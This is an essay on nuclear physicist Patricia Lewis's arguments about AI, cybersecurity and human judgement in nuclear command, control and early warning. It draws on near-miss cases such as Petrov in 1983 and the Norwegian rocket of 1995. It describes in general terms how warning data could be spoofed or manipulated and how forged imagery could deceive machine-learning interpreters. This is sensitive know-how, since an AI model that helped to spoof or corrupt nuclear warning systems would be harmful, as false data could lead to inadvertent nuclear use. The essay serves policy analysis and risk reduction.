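# Patricia Lewis on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and early warning

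## Patricia Lewis's work and the path from warning to launch

Patricia Lewis is a British and Irish nuclear physicist who has spent most of her career on arms control. She thinks that automating nuclear forces with artificial intelligence adds ways for a decision about nuclear weapons to go wrong, and that people must therefore stay responsible for it. She set out this view most fully in *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), which she wrote with Beyza Unal, a colleague at the London policy institute Chatham House. They argued against taking responsibility away from the people who work with these systems, because past near misses show how much human judgement helps to reduce misunderstandings. The worst outcome they considered was an inadvertent launch or detonation, and they thought leaders could cause such a launch by unknowingly relying on false data.

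Lewis took her doctorate in nuclear physics in Britain and was lecturing at the University of Auckland in the mid-1980s when the arms race led her to change her plans. In the Wilson Center's *Interview with Patricia Lewis* (2022), an oral history, she recalled President Reagan's "Star Wars" speech and the new missiles going into Europe, and described founding a New Zealand group of Scientists Against Nuclear Arms with two colleagues. Back in London, she joined VERTIC, a new centre that studied verification, the methods states use to check that others are keeping an agreement. She became its director, and from 1997 ran the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva for 11 years. After working at a nonproliferation centre in California, she moved to Chatham House, where she directed research on international security until the end of 2024. In both verification and missile warning,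 officials have to decide how far to trust readings from instruments.

In the interview, Lewis also explains why error worries her so much. She treats risk as probability multiplied by impact. The impact of a nuclear explosion is always high, even for a small weapon in an empty place. The probability is low most of the time but rises steeply in a crisis, when misinformation and misread signals lead people into mistakes. With nuclear weapons, she said, "there's no small mistake". She ranks preventing any further nuclear explosion above disarmament, and she expected some of her disarmament colleagues to dislike that ranking. Her concern about automation fits within this general account of how accidents happen, although the account does not refer to AI.

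### The sequence in the United States

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, procedures and equipment used to warn of an attack, support a decision and carry orders to nuclear forces. It begins with early warning, the detection of missile launches by satellites and radars and the assessment of their data. Every nuclear-armed state organizes NC3 differently. Unal and Lewis drew mainly on the United States, because more information about its system is public, and their account should not be read as describing Russia's or Pakistan's.

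The American sequence starts with satellites and ground-based systems, including large fixed radars, which detect launches as part of a structure called Integrated Threat Warning/Attack Assessment. The structure also depends on intelligence, weather support and space control centres and a missile warning centre, so a warning has already gone through a good deal of processing before any senior person hears of it.

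Officials must then confirm the warning before anyone can authorise a nuclear response. They must assess how reliable the data are, and at least two independent sources, such as radar and satellite, must point to the same event. Specialists call this rule dual phenomenology. A warning satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine, while a radar detects radio waves reflected off an object in flight, so a natural effect that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other at the same moment. Unal and Lewis accept the value of the rule but do not think it infallible, because an attacker who has compromised the communications could leave leaders to act without sufficient information.

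If both kinds of sensor indicate an attack, senior leaders hold a missile threat conference, with little time to confer. The secretary of defense and US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces, take part. The decision then lies with the president and the secretary of defense, whom the paper calls the National Command Authority. The president has final authority.

A launch order is sent as an emergency action message. It can travel by several fixed and mobile routes, on the ground and through space, and planners expect only some of them to survive an attack. Coded controls called Permissive Action Links help to authenticate the order and to lock or unlock the weapons. A submerged submarine can receive one-way messages at very long wavelengths, but to reply it has to surface or put up an antenna, which may give away its position. According to Unal and Lewis, a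 US submarine that receives an order at an unexpected time must still surface and validate it.

So a false alarm has to get past several groups of people before it can cause a launch, which is somewhat reassuring. But nobody after the second step sees the missiles for themselves. The conference and the president rely on what the sensors and assessment centres have sent them, and the crews act on the order.

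### Where machine learning could come in

Machine learning is software that derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by hand. Unal and Lewis were referring to this when they contrasted machines that would decide by learning from experience with older ones that give pre-programmed responses. Not all AI works this way. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article written without Lewis, her former Chatham House colleague Messmer (2025) counts rules-based systems as one of the two methods on which relevant AI models can be based.

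The 2018 paper does not go through the sequence and say where learned software might sit, but the likely places are not hard to find:

- At the sensors, it could separate the signature of a missile launch from other sources of heat or radar returns.
- During confirmation, it could compare satellite and radar tracks with intelligence and weather reports. There is a catch here. If one model interprets both feeds, a single flaw in the model can affect both, and the two confirmations are no longer really independent.
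- At the conference, it could summarise the evidence, estimate where the missiles will land or set out possible responses.
- On the communications side, it could look for intruders or find a working route for a message. This is the one benefit that Unal and Lewis mention themselves: they expected AI to create opportunities for better cybersecurity as well as new risks.

All of these uses provide warning or support decisions, and a person still decides. Software could have the authority to launch only through pre-delegation, which means giving a subordinate or a machine advance authority to make a decision. Unal and Lewis treated handing decisions to AI-based systems as a possible future risk, and warned that it would probably change the safety, resilience and integrity of the whole weapons system.

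Most of the explicit assurances governments have given concern launch authority. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch. The article also argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political and military choice, so AI will not replace the president. That may well be right, and it is a fair answer to anyone who fears a computer starting a war unprompted. It does much less to address Lewis's concern, because a president can make an entirely human decision based on a false report.

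### Perimeter

The standard example of automation close to the launch decision is Perimeter, a Soviet back-up command system from the Cold War. It was meant to make retaliation possible even after a strike on the normal chain of command. Outside observers believed it was designed to respond to a strike automatically.

Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel in the Russian Strategic Rocket Forces, disputed this in a 1994 newspaper article that Unal and Lewis cite. He wrote that the system was never fully automatic, even during the Cold War, and that only a crew could carry out the launch order. His service operated Russia's land-based missiles, which gives his account some weight, but it is still one officer's testimony about a secret system. It also cannot establish what Russia has now, which Unal and Lewis leave open.

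If Yarynich was right, the system could pass an order along, but people still had to act on it and could in principle have refused. In the other version, the Soviet leadership had given the decision to a machine. Neither version needs machine learning, because a fixed rule that triggers a launch when certain conditions hold would be enough. Banning AI from nuclear command would therefore not ensure that people remain part of it.

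Advance instructions can also go to people. In the Wilson Center interview, Lewis said a British prime minister would probably "press the button" through a letter on board a submarine. The letter would tell the crew what to do if they hear nothing from home and conclude that everyone there is dead. She contrasted this with a US president, who might have to decide on the spot.

Unal and Lewis give a second Russian example, an unmanned nuclear-armed submarine that the Pentagon code-named Kanyon. This example is weaker for their purpose because a submarine that steers itself after people have sent it out is different from software that can decide on a nuclear attack, and they do not say who would give the submarine its orders.

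### What Lewis has written

Very little of Lewis's work on nuclear risk is about AI, and she wrote most of the relevant pieces with other people. In date order, the main items are these:

- 2014: *Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House report with Heather Williams, Benoît Pelopidas and Sasan Aghlani on cases of near nuclear use. Its place in the AI argument is indirect. The 2018 paper cites it as the evidence that human judgement matters.
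- 2016: *Space, the Final Frontier for Cybersecurity?*, with David Livingstone. This is a paper on the security of satellites, and the source the 2018 paper cites when it defines spoofing, the creation of false information that appears to come from a legitimate source.
- 2017: a chapter with Unal, "Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons Systems", in a UNIDIR volume on nuclear weapons risks. It identified parts of nuclear weapons systems that might be open to cyberattack, among them robotic autonomous systems.
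- 2018: Unal and Lewis, the main source for her position. Even here AI takes up only three paragraphs of a 24-page paper on cybersecurity. The paper drew on a meeting at Chatham House in July 2017 that brought together nuclear, cyber and AI specialists.
- 2019: a book chapter on nuclear weapons as a "wicked problem". Lewis later explained the idea to the Wilson Center: there is no single solution, only many pathways to a set of solutions, and nobody can be sure in advance which will work.
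- 2022: the Wilson Center interview, in which AI appears once, as a research tool. Chatham House and Imperial College London had been using it to build a model of how people make decisions in nuclear policy, and were turning the results into a game.
- 2023: a Chatham House comment with Yasmin Afina on whether nuclear governance offers a model for governing AI.
- December 2024: Chatham House's *Patricia Lewis* (2024), an interview to mark her departure. It deals with her first memory of the bomb, as a five-year-old during the Cuban Missile Crisis, with her route into physics, and with women whom histories of the field have left out.

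Other people's publications cannot show what Lewis thinks where she has not said so herself. She told the Wilson Center that there is no Chatham House view on anything, and that colleagues are free to publish the opposite of what she thinks. She also sits on the board of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose researchers work directly on this subject, for instance in *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), but her board seat does not show that she agrees with their reports.

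Since leaving Chatham House, Lewis has worked as an independent consultant in Cork. The biography on SIPRI's *Governing Board* page also lists her as a member of a space advisory board for the European Union's diplomatic service, and as co-chair of the Scientific Advisory Group set up under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty, in force since 2021, bans nuclear weapons for the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. The treaty's member states nominate the Group's 15 members, but the members serve as individuals. In *The Scientific Advisory Group for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Lewis and Mian (2025) introduced the Group's work and reprinted its statement on the 80th anniversary of the first nuclear weapons. In their commentary, they call for research into inadvertent nuclear use and do not mention AI.

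The TPNW Scientific Advisory Group's *Update to the 2023 report of the Scientific Advisory Group* (2025) briefly welcomes the Biden–Xi agreement on human control as a development that "could prevent some new nuclear risks". Lewis was a member when the Group submitted the paper, and the statement agrees with what she and Unal had written seven years earlier, but it is the Group's collective statement.

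The treaty's member states later took up the same point at their first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026 and to which the Group was due to report. They called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the 75 countries also warned of the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command and control. The nine states with nuclear weapons boycotted the meeting.

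## How false data could reach decision-makers

Lewis and Unal's argument about false data is mostly about cybersecurity, and AI comes into it late. They first made it in their chapter for *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks*, the UNIDIR volume edited by Borrie, Caughley and Wan (2017), and then at greater length in the 2018 Chatham House paper. In the chapter they call cyber vulnerability in nuclear weapons systems "all about connectivity and data integrity". Connectivity determines how many routes into a system exist, and data integrity means that the data received match the data sent.

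### Jamming, manipulation and spoofing

Unal and Lewis define three kinds of interference by what the attacker does. The definitions also imply that the person affected would experience each kind quite differently.

In jamming, the attacker blocks or overloads a channel so that messages or radar tracks don't reach an officer. This is bad in a crisis, but the officer at least knows that something is missing. Data manipulation is harder to notice because a real message arrives from a real source, but its contents are wrong. In spoofing, the attacker makes up the whole message, and the receiver takes it for genuine. Unal and Lewis single out spoofing as the method that could take over a decision, with potentially devastating results.

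Radar deception is much older than computer networks. In the early 1960s, the United States fed false images to Soviet air-defence radars in Cuba to find out how good the radars and their operators were. Unal and Lewis argue that digital spoofing now adds to this older form of deception.

In the 2017 chapter, Lewis and Unal worry more about the control systems that relay live readings from sensors to command centres than about stolen data. They say that theft of personnel records or building plans need not lead to danger.

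### The 13 vulnerable areas

Both publications list 13 areas that might be open to attack. Lewis and Unal do not group them, but they sort fairly naturally by function:

- Passing messages (four areas): the links between command centres, the links between allied command centres, the links from command stations to missiles and the platforms that carry them, and the data that missiles send back.
- Working out what is happening (two): the centres that gather and interpret intelligence, and live weather information.
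- Aiming and navigation (four): targeting information loaded before launch, live targeting information from satellites, the same from ground stations, and the position of the submarine or other launch platform.
- Building, moving and running equipment (three): computers in laboratories and assembly plants, computers in transport, and robotic autonomous systems.

Only the first two groups look likely to give a leader a false picture of an attack. Interference with most of the others would instead make a weapon fail or miss. The list does not name early-warning satellites or radars. Unal and Lewis discussed them separately in 2018, writing that large fixed radars are open to manipulation and that the data satellites transmit are even more exposed.

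The 2017 chapter refers to interference with two NASA Earth-observation satellites in 2007 and 2008, and to an attack on a US weather satellite system in 2014. It also describes a 2016 software error, with no attacker involved, that left 15 of the US Air Force's GPS satellites broadcasting signals that were wrong by 13 microseconds and caused 12 hours of faults for telecommunications companies. These incidents are decent evidence that outsiders can interfere with some satellites and that small errors can have widespread effects. None of them involved missile-warning satellites, which are presumably better protected, so they don't show that anyone has got into one.

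### Why two sensors may not be enough

Unal and Lewis call dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule, "not infallible" because of interference with communications. They do not explain the mechanism, but it is easy to infer. The sensors are independent, but their readings travel over networks and come together at warning centres, so a fault at a point that both feeds pass through can corrupt both.

An invented example gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose that each sensor gives a false warning 1 time in 1,000, and that the errors are independent. Both sensors will then be wrong together 1 time in 1,000,000:

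$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Now suppose that 1 time in 10,000 something compromises a shared point and makes the same false attack appear in both feeds. The chance of a false double confirmation becomes roughly:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{9{,}900}$$

That is about 100 times more likely than before, even though the compromise is ten times rarer than an error in either sensor. Better sensors would barely reduce the risk. If each one gave a false warning only 1 time in 10,000, independent errors would coincide 1 time in 100 million, but the total chance of both giving a false warning would still be about 1 in 10,000 because of the compromise.

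None of these numbers describes a real system, and the result depends heavily on the last one. If only 1 compromise in 100 produced matching false warnings, the shared route would add just 1 in 1,000,000 to the overall risk, doubling it. Designers of nuclear systems also know about this problem. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) lists avoiding a single shared vulnerability among the safeguards nuclear states have developed.

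Still, something close to the example has happened without an attacker. In November 1979, a training tape ended up in a working computer at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), and US commanders briefly believed that 200 Soviet missiles were coming. Lewis and Unal use this incident in the 2017 chapter to illustrate one form a cyberattack could take. It's a good illustration because, as Stanford cyber policy researcher Herbert Lin explains in a 2025 article (Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*), a realistic training tape supplies all the sensor data that a real attack would produce. Comparing one reading with another would therefore not expose it.

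### Doubt without a false warning

An attacker can also do damage without creating any warning. Unal and Lewis describe hostile software, planted in peacetime, that stays inactive until, say, a launch order arrives. The state that owns the system might find the software after days or years, or never. Most major states are presumably preparing such operations, so a government has reason to wonder whether its own systems are compromised even if nobody has touched them.

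Unal and Lewis cite news reports that the United States infiltrated parts of North Korea's missile programme and caused tests to fail. If the reports are right, North Korean engineers would have had to wonder after every failed launch whether the fault was their own.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a rival believing that retaliation would follow an attack. Unal and Lewis think that known or suspected weaknesses would undermine this belief, and with it the guarantees that nuclear-armed states give to allies. But they also note that if one side has secretly disabled the other's weapons, the victim may still believe that they work. Both sides then feel confident in a crisis and take more risks. Leaders may therefore trust their forces too little or too much, depending on whether they suspect a weakness, and it is hard to predict which would happen in a given crisis.

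A state that finds the intruder must then guess whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage. Wan, Kastelic and Krabill (2021), in *The Cyber–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that it remains unclear, sometimes deliberately, which cyber operations could lead a state to respond with nuclear weapons. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review mentioned cyberattacks as possible grounds for considering such a response.

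In 2017, Lewis and Unal suggested that the most significant effect of cyberattacks might be to make people question whether information was certain. Yet in the same paragraph they praise a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 not to trust his computers. These positions are compatible only if the effect of doubt depends on what is doubted. Doubt about an incoming warning is a reason to wait, but people have a reason to hurry if they doubt that their own missiles or communications will still work in ten minutes.

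### How strong the cyber argument is

Unal and Lewis say that attempts to attack nuclear weapons systems are relatively likely and becoming more so. They do not put a number on this or estimate how often an attempt would succeed, which matters more. They acknowledge that the probabilities are hard to quantify and propose describing threat levels in words instead. This is reasonable given the secrecy, but their work therefore cannot supply the third number in the example above.

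They also decline to rank the threats, arguing that any one of them could compromise an entire system. This does not really follow, since some routes may be far easier than others or do far more harm, and in the 2017 chapter the same two researchers insisted that some attacks on data are much more serious than others. They say a later study should compare the levels of threat. Their reliance on American sources also limits the analysis, because the risk of acting on false data may be greatest in a country whose systems no outsider can describe.

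Two months after the paper came out, Unal (2018), writing without Lewis in *Cyber Armageddon*, said that attacking a nuclear weapons system "would require extraordinary state-level capabilities", including access to closed networks. In a more alarming passage about satellites in their 2017 chapter, Lewis and Unal had written that cyber technologies were within reach of most states and of non-state groups, and gave small governments and terrorists new opportunities for high-impact attacks. The two statements concern different targets, so they don't directly contradict each other, but Unal's later one seems the better guide to who could attack nuclear command itself.

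If she is right, there are few possible attackers, and most have little reason to convince a nuclear-armed rival that it is under attack, because the rival might fire back. A deliberately faked missile attack therefore seems the least likely of the dangers they describe. It seems more plausible that a state would break in to spy on or disable a system and accidentally corrupt some data, or that the owner would discover the intrusion at a bad moment.

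The historical record is inconclusive. According to Wan and colleagues, the known cases of interference consist of disrupting strategic communications and feeding false targets to radars. They cite Unal and Lewis for the false radar targets, so this isn't independent confirmation. The Cold War false alarms that Wan and colleagues describe came from faulty components, misread natural phenomena and human error. In their 2017 chapter, Lewis and Unal concede that existing defences may be adequate to prevent serious effects.

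### What AI adds

In 2018, Unal and Lewis said little about how AI would improve cybersecurity, or how the complexity it brings would add to the risk. Their closest example was a Russian electronic warfare device, then in development, for imitating jets, rockets or a missile attack, but they didn't show that it used AI. The 2017 chapter has a more general warning that AI and robotic systems could not yet take account of everything about security that matters to people, and that misjudgements built into early versions might have unforeseen consequences.

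More evidence is available now, but the evidence on cyber operations is still indirect. In September 2026, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already supporting cyber operations and intelligence analysis around nuclear forces. She also cited a report by the AI company Anthropic with evidence that states and other groups had tried to use advanced AI for cyber, influence and military-related activities. She did not describe an AI-assisted attack on a nuclear system. AI could reduce the expertise an attacker needs, which would make Unal's word "extraordinary" too strong, but the attacker would still have to get into a closed network.

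Deepfakes, realistic fake audio, images or video made with AI, require no such access. Lin argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that language models let people with little expertise produce enormous volumes of false content, which increases the number of possible culprits. The Irregular Warfare Center reports that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. The Center's view that this could easily have led to a longer war is speculation, but AI Frontiers reports that US and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated imagery and passed it on.

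A fake recording doesn't pass through a warning satellite or a radar, so dual phenomenology does nothing to stop it. It would affect what leaders expect. Someone who has just heard the other side's commander announce a nuclear alert is more likely to interpret an ambiguous radar track as an attack.

Third, attackers may try to fool the software itself. Coda Story describes how scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory made satellite images showing vegetation that did not exist, and suggests that someone could do the same with missile launchers. If a machine-learning system interprets the images, the forger may need to deceive only that system. AI Frontiers notes that making AI resistant to manipulated inputs has proved very hard, and that the Chinese military has used wargames to practise ways for AI systems to distort each other's view of events.

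Militaries still have good reasons to want this software. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile, which should reduce false tracks. Other tools could look for odd patterns in sensor readings and alert operators to faulty sensors. Such tools would help with the problem Unal and Lewis describe, provided that nobody has tampered with them.

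Combining the feeds is riskier. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was seeking AI to make sense of missile-defence data. According to a Ukrainian summary of the report, InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), one system would merge radar, satellite, video and intelligence data and show a result within five seconds, or ideally two. The system is meant for air and missile defence, and nobody has said that it will feed nuclear warning. If a similar system did, it would be a shared point like the one in the invented example. Opacity, the difficulty of knowing why a machine-learning system gave a particular output, would make a corrupted result harder to spot.

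Lin thinks that an AI combining all the warning data during the training-tape incident of November 1979 would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. Someone had to check information outside the sensor data to see that it wasn't, and deepfakes make that information less reliable too. Erin Dumbacher, writing in Foreign Affairs in December 2025, wants people to keep control of early warning at least until engineers can prevent AI from generating false information or treating spoofed information as real. Lin writes that no country's specific uses of AI in nuclear command and control are publicly known, so it is unclear how far any state has already given AI that control.

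## Automation bias and the value of human judgement

Once a false warning is on a screen, the next safeguard is the person reading it. In 2018, Unal and Lewis worried that relying too heavily on an autonomous system can lead to automation bias, which means accepting an automated system's output without question. They applied the term to machines as well as people. One program can use another's output without checking it, and the result then looks to a person as if two stages have agreed when only one has analysed the evidence.

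Unal and Lewis's remedy is rigorous monitoring of automated information, which requires both sceptical people and algorithms that can critically analyse what they receive. They don't explain how to get either. The algorithms may be harder to get, because a checking program that learned from the same data as the program it checks could make the same mistakes, and operators might start deferring to the checker. Unal and Lewis also admit that protection based on human judgement is open to human error.

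The evidence they give for automation bias itself is thin. They cite a blog post and a 2010 review article on how people use automation, but give no figures for how often anyone in a nuclear role defers to a machine. Messmer has examples closer to the subject, though they involve conventional weapons. In 2003 the US Patriot missile defence system shot down several friendly aircraft even though human operators were in the loop. Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, reportedly made many errors, and its operators reportedly had too little time to verify its recommendations.

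So having a person present is not enough. These may not be pure cases of automation bias, because someone with no time to check a recommendation may accept it without trusting it. Training people to be sceptical would help with misplaced trust but do little for an operator who has only seconds.

### The 13 cases

Unal and Lewis base their claim that near misses show human judgement to be vital on *Too Close for Comfort*, in which Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) collected 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. They looked for incidents in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of misjudgement or misperception. They excluded accidents with the weapons themselves, as well as the Berlin crisis of 1961, which they thought deliberate strategy had driven, because they were interested in how human factors such as prudent judgement prevent nuclear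 use.

The attempted Soviet coup of 1991 fits these criteria less well than some other cases. The plotters took President Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase, but the report doesn't describe anyone planning to use it.

Lewis and her co-authors concluded that the probability of inadvertent nuclear use was higher than most people had thought, and that individuals had on several occasions "saved the day", often by ignoring protocol. They called the quality these individuals showed prudence, meaning recognition of how much one does not know when making the decision, and distinguished it from both trained judgement and pure gut feeling. They still recommended training military staff in judgement and in listening to their intuition, which is slightly inconsistent if training was not what had worked.

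Five of the cases grew out of escalating conflicts, such as the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. Four others involved a lost message, a spy's emergency signal, a NATO exercise and the Soviet coup. Only four began with missile-warning equipment, and these bear most directly on automation:

| Date | What set off the alarm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A training tape in a working US computer | A check with a separate radar |
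| June 1980 | A faulty US computer chip | Other warning systems showed no missiles |
| September 1983 | Sunlight on a Soviet satellite's sensors | An officer judged the alarm to be false |
| January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket on Russian radar | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

In 1980, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then in a second call that there were 2,200. He was a minute from informing the president when a third call told him that no other system had detected them. Data from a second source showed that the alarm was false, as it did in 1979 on this account, though Lin credits information from outside the sensors in the 1979 case. Both cases are good evidence for dual phenomenology, but weaker evidence for the value of human judgement, since a computer could also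 have made the comparison.

### Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering for a sick colleague at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile, then four more. Protocol required him to tell his superiors immediately.

Petrov first tried to verify the warning. Readings from other satellites matched it, but they came from the same kind of sensor. Bad weather ruled out a visual check, and no radar data supported the warning. The system gave its report the highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he did not think such certainty was possible in those conditions. He also thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

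He reported a false alarm, although he later put the odds that he was right at 50/50. It took another 15 to 20 minutes to confirm that he was. Sunlight had reflected onto the satellite's infrared sensors.

Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) provide much of this detail in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, a Chatham House paper that Lewis commented on in draft but did not write. Petrov's scepticism was unusually well informed. As Unal and colleagues stress, he was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the main computer, and he knew that the Soviet authorities had rushed the system into service.

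Almost everything known about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own later interviews, because he kept no log that night, an omission for which his superiors reprimanded him. In one of the two Chatham House publications he recalls a reliability code of two, but the other gives it as three.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. A month earlier, Norway had written to neighbouring states, including Russia, with the launch site, the expected landing areas and a range of dates. The message apparently never reached the radar crew at Olenegorsk in the Russian Arctic. The rocket was larger than Norway's earlier ones, and on radar it looked very much like a Trident, a nuclear missile that American submarines carry.

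Russian officials considered whether a single missile was meant to disable their radars with an electromagnetic pulse before a larger attack, or to hit the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula. According to Lewis and colleagues, President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase within minutes. He discussed the rocket by phone with General Mikhail Kolesnikov for several more minutes, until its track showed it would land outside Russia.

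Unal and colleagues are much less sure about this ending. They found it unclear when Yeltsin became involved. Some experts told them in confidence that the briefcase episode, the most famous part of the story, may have been staged the next day to show off the readiness of his forces.

The 2022 paper treats nuclear decision-making as a complex system, one whose parts interact so that nobody can predict its behaviour by examining each part separately. The 1995 rocket incident fits this description well. The rocket flew as planned and the radar tracked it correctly, but a letter did not get from a foreign ministry to a radar station, and people misread what the radar showed. Testing the radar, or an AI model that interpreted its data, would not have revealed the problem.

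### Does the record support the inference?

The cases show that people have sometimes stopped a false alarm, but are much weaker evidence that human judgement is reliable or better than the alternatives.

Lewis and colleagues looked for incidents in which prudence prevented nuclear use, so their cases were bound to show prudence. They acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and that other interpretations are possible. Choosing different cases would not solve a further problem. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so an officer who had dismissed every warning without looking would have a perfect record. The history therefore cannot show how often a sceptical officer would dismiss a real attack, which is what military planners worry about.

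Another difficulty is that people also caused the danger. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow, thought war might have started and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait. Arkhipov deserves the credit he gets, but so does the rule that three senior officers on B-59 had to agree before a launch. On the other three submarines in the group, two were enough.

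Human judgement failed in the same month as Petrov's decision, in a case that is not among the 13. On 1 September 1983, Soviet controllers mistook a Korean airliner for an American surveillance plane. The fighter pilot following it reported flashing lights, but nobody on the ground reconsidered, and he received the order to fire. All 269 people on board died. The country, the tensions and the kind of mistake were much the same as in Petrov's case.

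Unal and colleagues distinguish bias, which pushes judgements in a consistent direction, from noise, which makes similar people reach different conclusions from the same information. One of the 13 cases comes close to demonstrating noise. In November 1962, the British and American handlers of Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for both countries, each received his signal that an attack was imminent. The British handler guessed that the Soviets had caught Penkovsky and told nobody. The American handler passed the signal on, his superiors made further checks, and no war followed.

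Passing on a false alarm is far short of launching a missile, which affects how much credit Petrov should get. His superiors might well have also concluded that the alarm was false. According to some accounts, the system had already alerted the General Staff automatically before he decided. Soviet policy probably also required more evidence than a first warning before a launch. Petrov removed a serious danger, but nobody can know whether he prevented a war.

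Historians disagree most about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union raised the alert level of some of its forces, and a double agent in London reported that Moscow feared a real attack. Lewis and colleagues include it as a near miss, but they also quote a Soviet General Staff officer, Andrian Danilevich, who said nobody at headquarters had believed an attack was imminent.

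Unal and colleagues cite historians on both sides, including Simon Miles, who wrote "The War Scare that Wasn't". They consider the dispute irrelevant to their analysis of complexity, but it is relevant to the argument from near misses, because if Danilevich was right, there was much less for good judgement to prevent.

Unal and colleagues are more cautious about human judgement than Unal and Lewis were in the cybersecurity paper four years earlier. They think it has often averted disaster but are uncertain whether it will always be enough. They want people to oversee automated systems because both people and computers make mistakes. They also recommend training duty officers to recognise their own biases and to rehearse crises mentally.

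The evidence justifies having someone in the warning chain who can doubt the machine and has other information to check it against, but it seems to support little beyond that. It does not show that a typical officer would do what Petrov did.

### When a better system does worse

Automation bias can also cancel out the benefit of better equipment. Take an invented example. An old warning system produces 100 false alarms over some long period. Its operator is sceptical and passes on only 5% of them, so 5 reach senior leaders. A better system produces only 20 false alarms in the same period, but its operator has come to trust it and passes on 50%:

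$$100 \times 0.05 = 5 \qquad\qquad 20 \times 0.50 = 10$$

The new system produces a fifth as many false alarms, yet twice as many reach the leaders. If the operator passed on 25% of the new system's 20 false alarms, 5 would reach the leaders, the same number as with the old system. If the operator passed on 10%, only 2 would reach them, and the new system would be a clear improvement.

Some extra trust would be reasonable, because an alarm from the better system is more likely to be real. Trust becomes a problem if it grows faster than accuracy, which could easily happen because an operator who rarely sees a false alarm gets little practice in recognising one. The example leaves out real attacks, which a more trusting operator would be less likely to dismiss, and none of its percentages come from a real warning centre. It shows only that accuracy figures for the software are not enough to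 judge whether the software and its operator are safer together.

### Opacity and the case for AI

Messmer argues that Petrov could question his system partly because he understood it, and that the opacity of machine learning may make such questioning harder. Unal and Lewis do not mention opacity in their 2018 passage on automation.

Messmer points out that neural networks learn patterns from data but do not recognise them the way people do, which makes their decisions hard to understand and sometimes impossible to replicate. Operators may then have too little time or information to challenge a wrong answer. The point about replication is a bit too strong, since engineers can usually make a fixed network give the same output for the same input. But they often cannot explain that output or predict what a slightly different input would produce.

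It is less clear that an opaque system would have stopped Petrov from doubting the alarm. One of his best reasons for doubt was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and he didn't need to understand the software to see that. He also didn't know at the time that reflected sunlight had caused the alarm. Opacity would matter more for his other reasons, such as his suspicion of the reliability rating. An operator who sees only "attack, 99% confidence" cannot tell what the 99% is based on.

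Human judgement is opaque too. Petrov spoke of a funny feeling in his gut, and Unal and colleagues note that people who act on intuition generally cannot say why they chose one option over another. Engineers can at least test a neural network on thousands of recorded sensor readings and count its errors, which is hard to do with a human officer.

Such testing works only if the recordings resemble the real event. Messmer's other main objection is that very little data from nuclear crises exists, so a system trained on other crises could misread a nuclear one. This objection is strongest against software meant to judge an adversary's intentions. It has less force against software that only recognises launches, because regular missile tests and space launches provide training data. But that data is most likely to lack rare conditions, such as the unusual alignment of satellite, Earth and sun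 that caused the false alarm of 1983.

Messmer sees benefits in using AI for early warning. It can spot patterns faster than people and analyse data more comprehensively, and she thinks this could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. In 1995, for instance, software that compared radar tracks with announced launches might have identified the Norwegian rocket almost at once, if someone had entered Norway's letter into the database.

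Her argument assumes that a faster and fuller picture would calm people down, and Able Archer gives some reason to doubt this. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual Soviet activity during the exercise and advised against raising the alert level of US forces. The American warning network had not shown him how extensive the Soviet alert was. When he later learned its extent, he wrote that he was no longer certain what he would have advised had he known.

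## Decision time and the safeguards Lewis proposes

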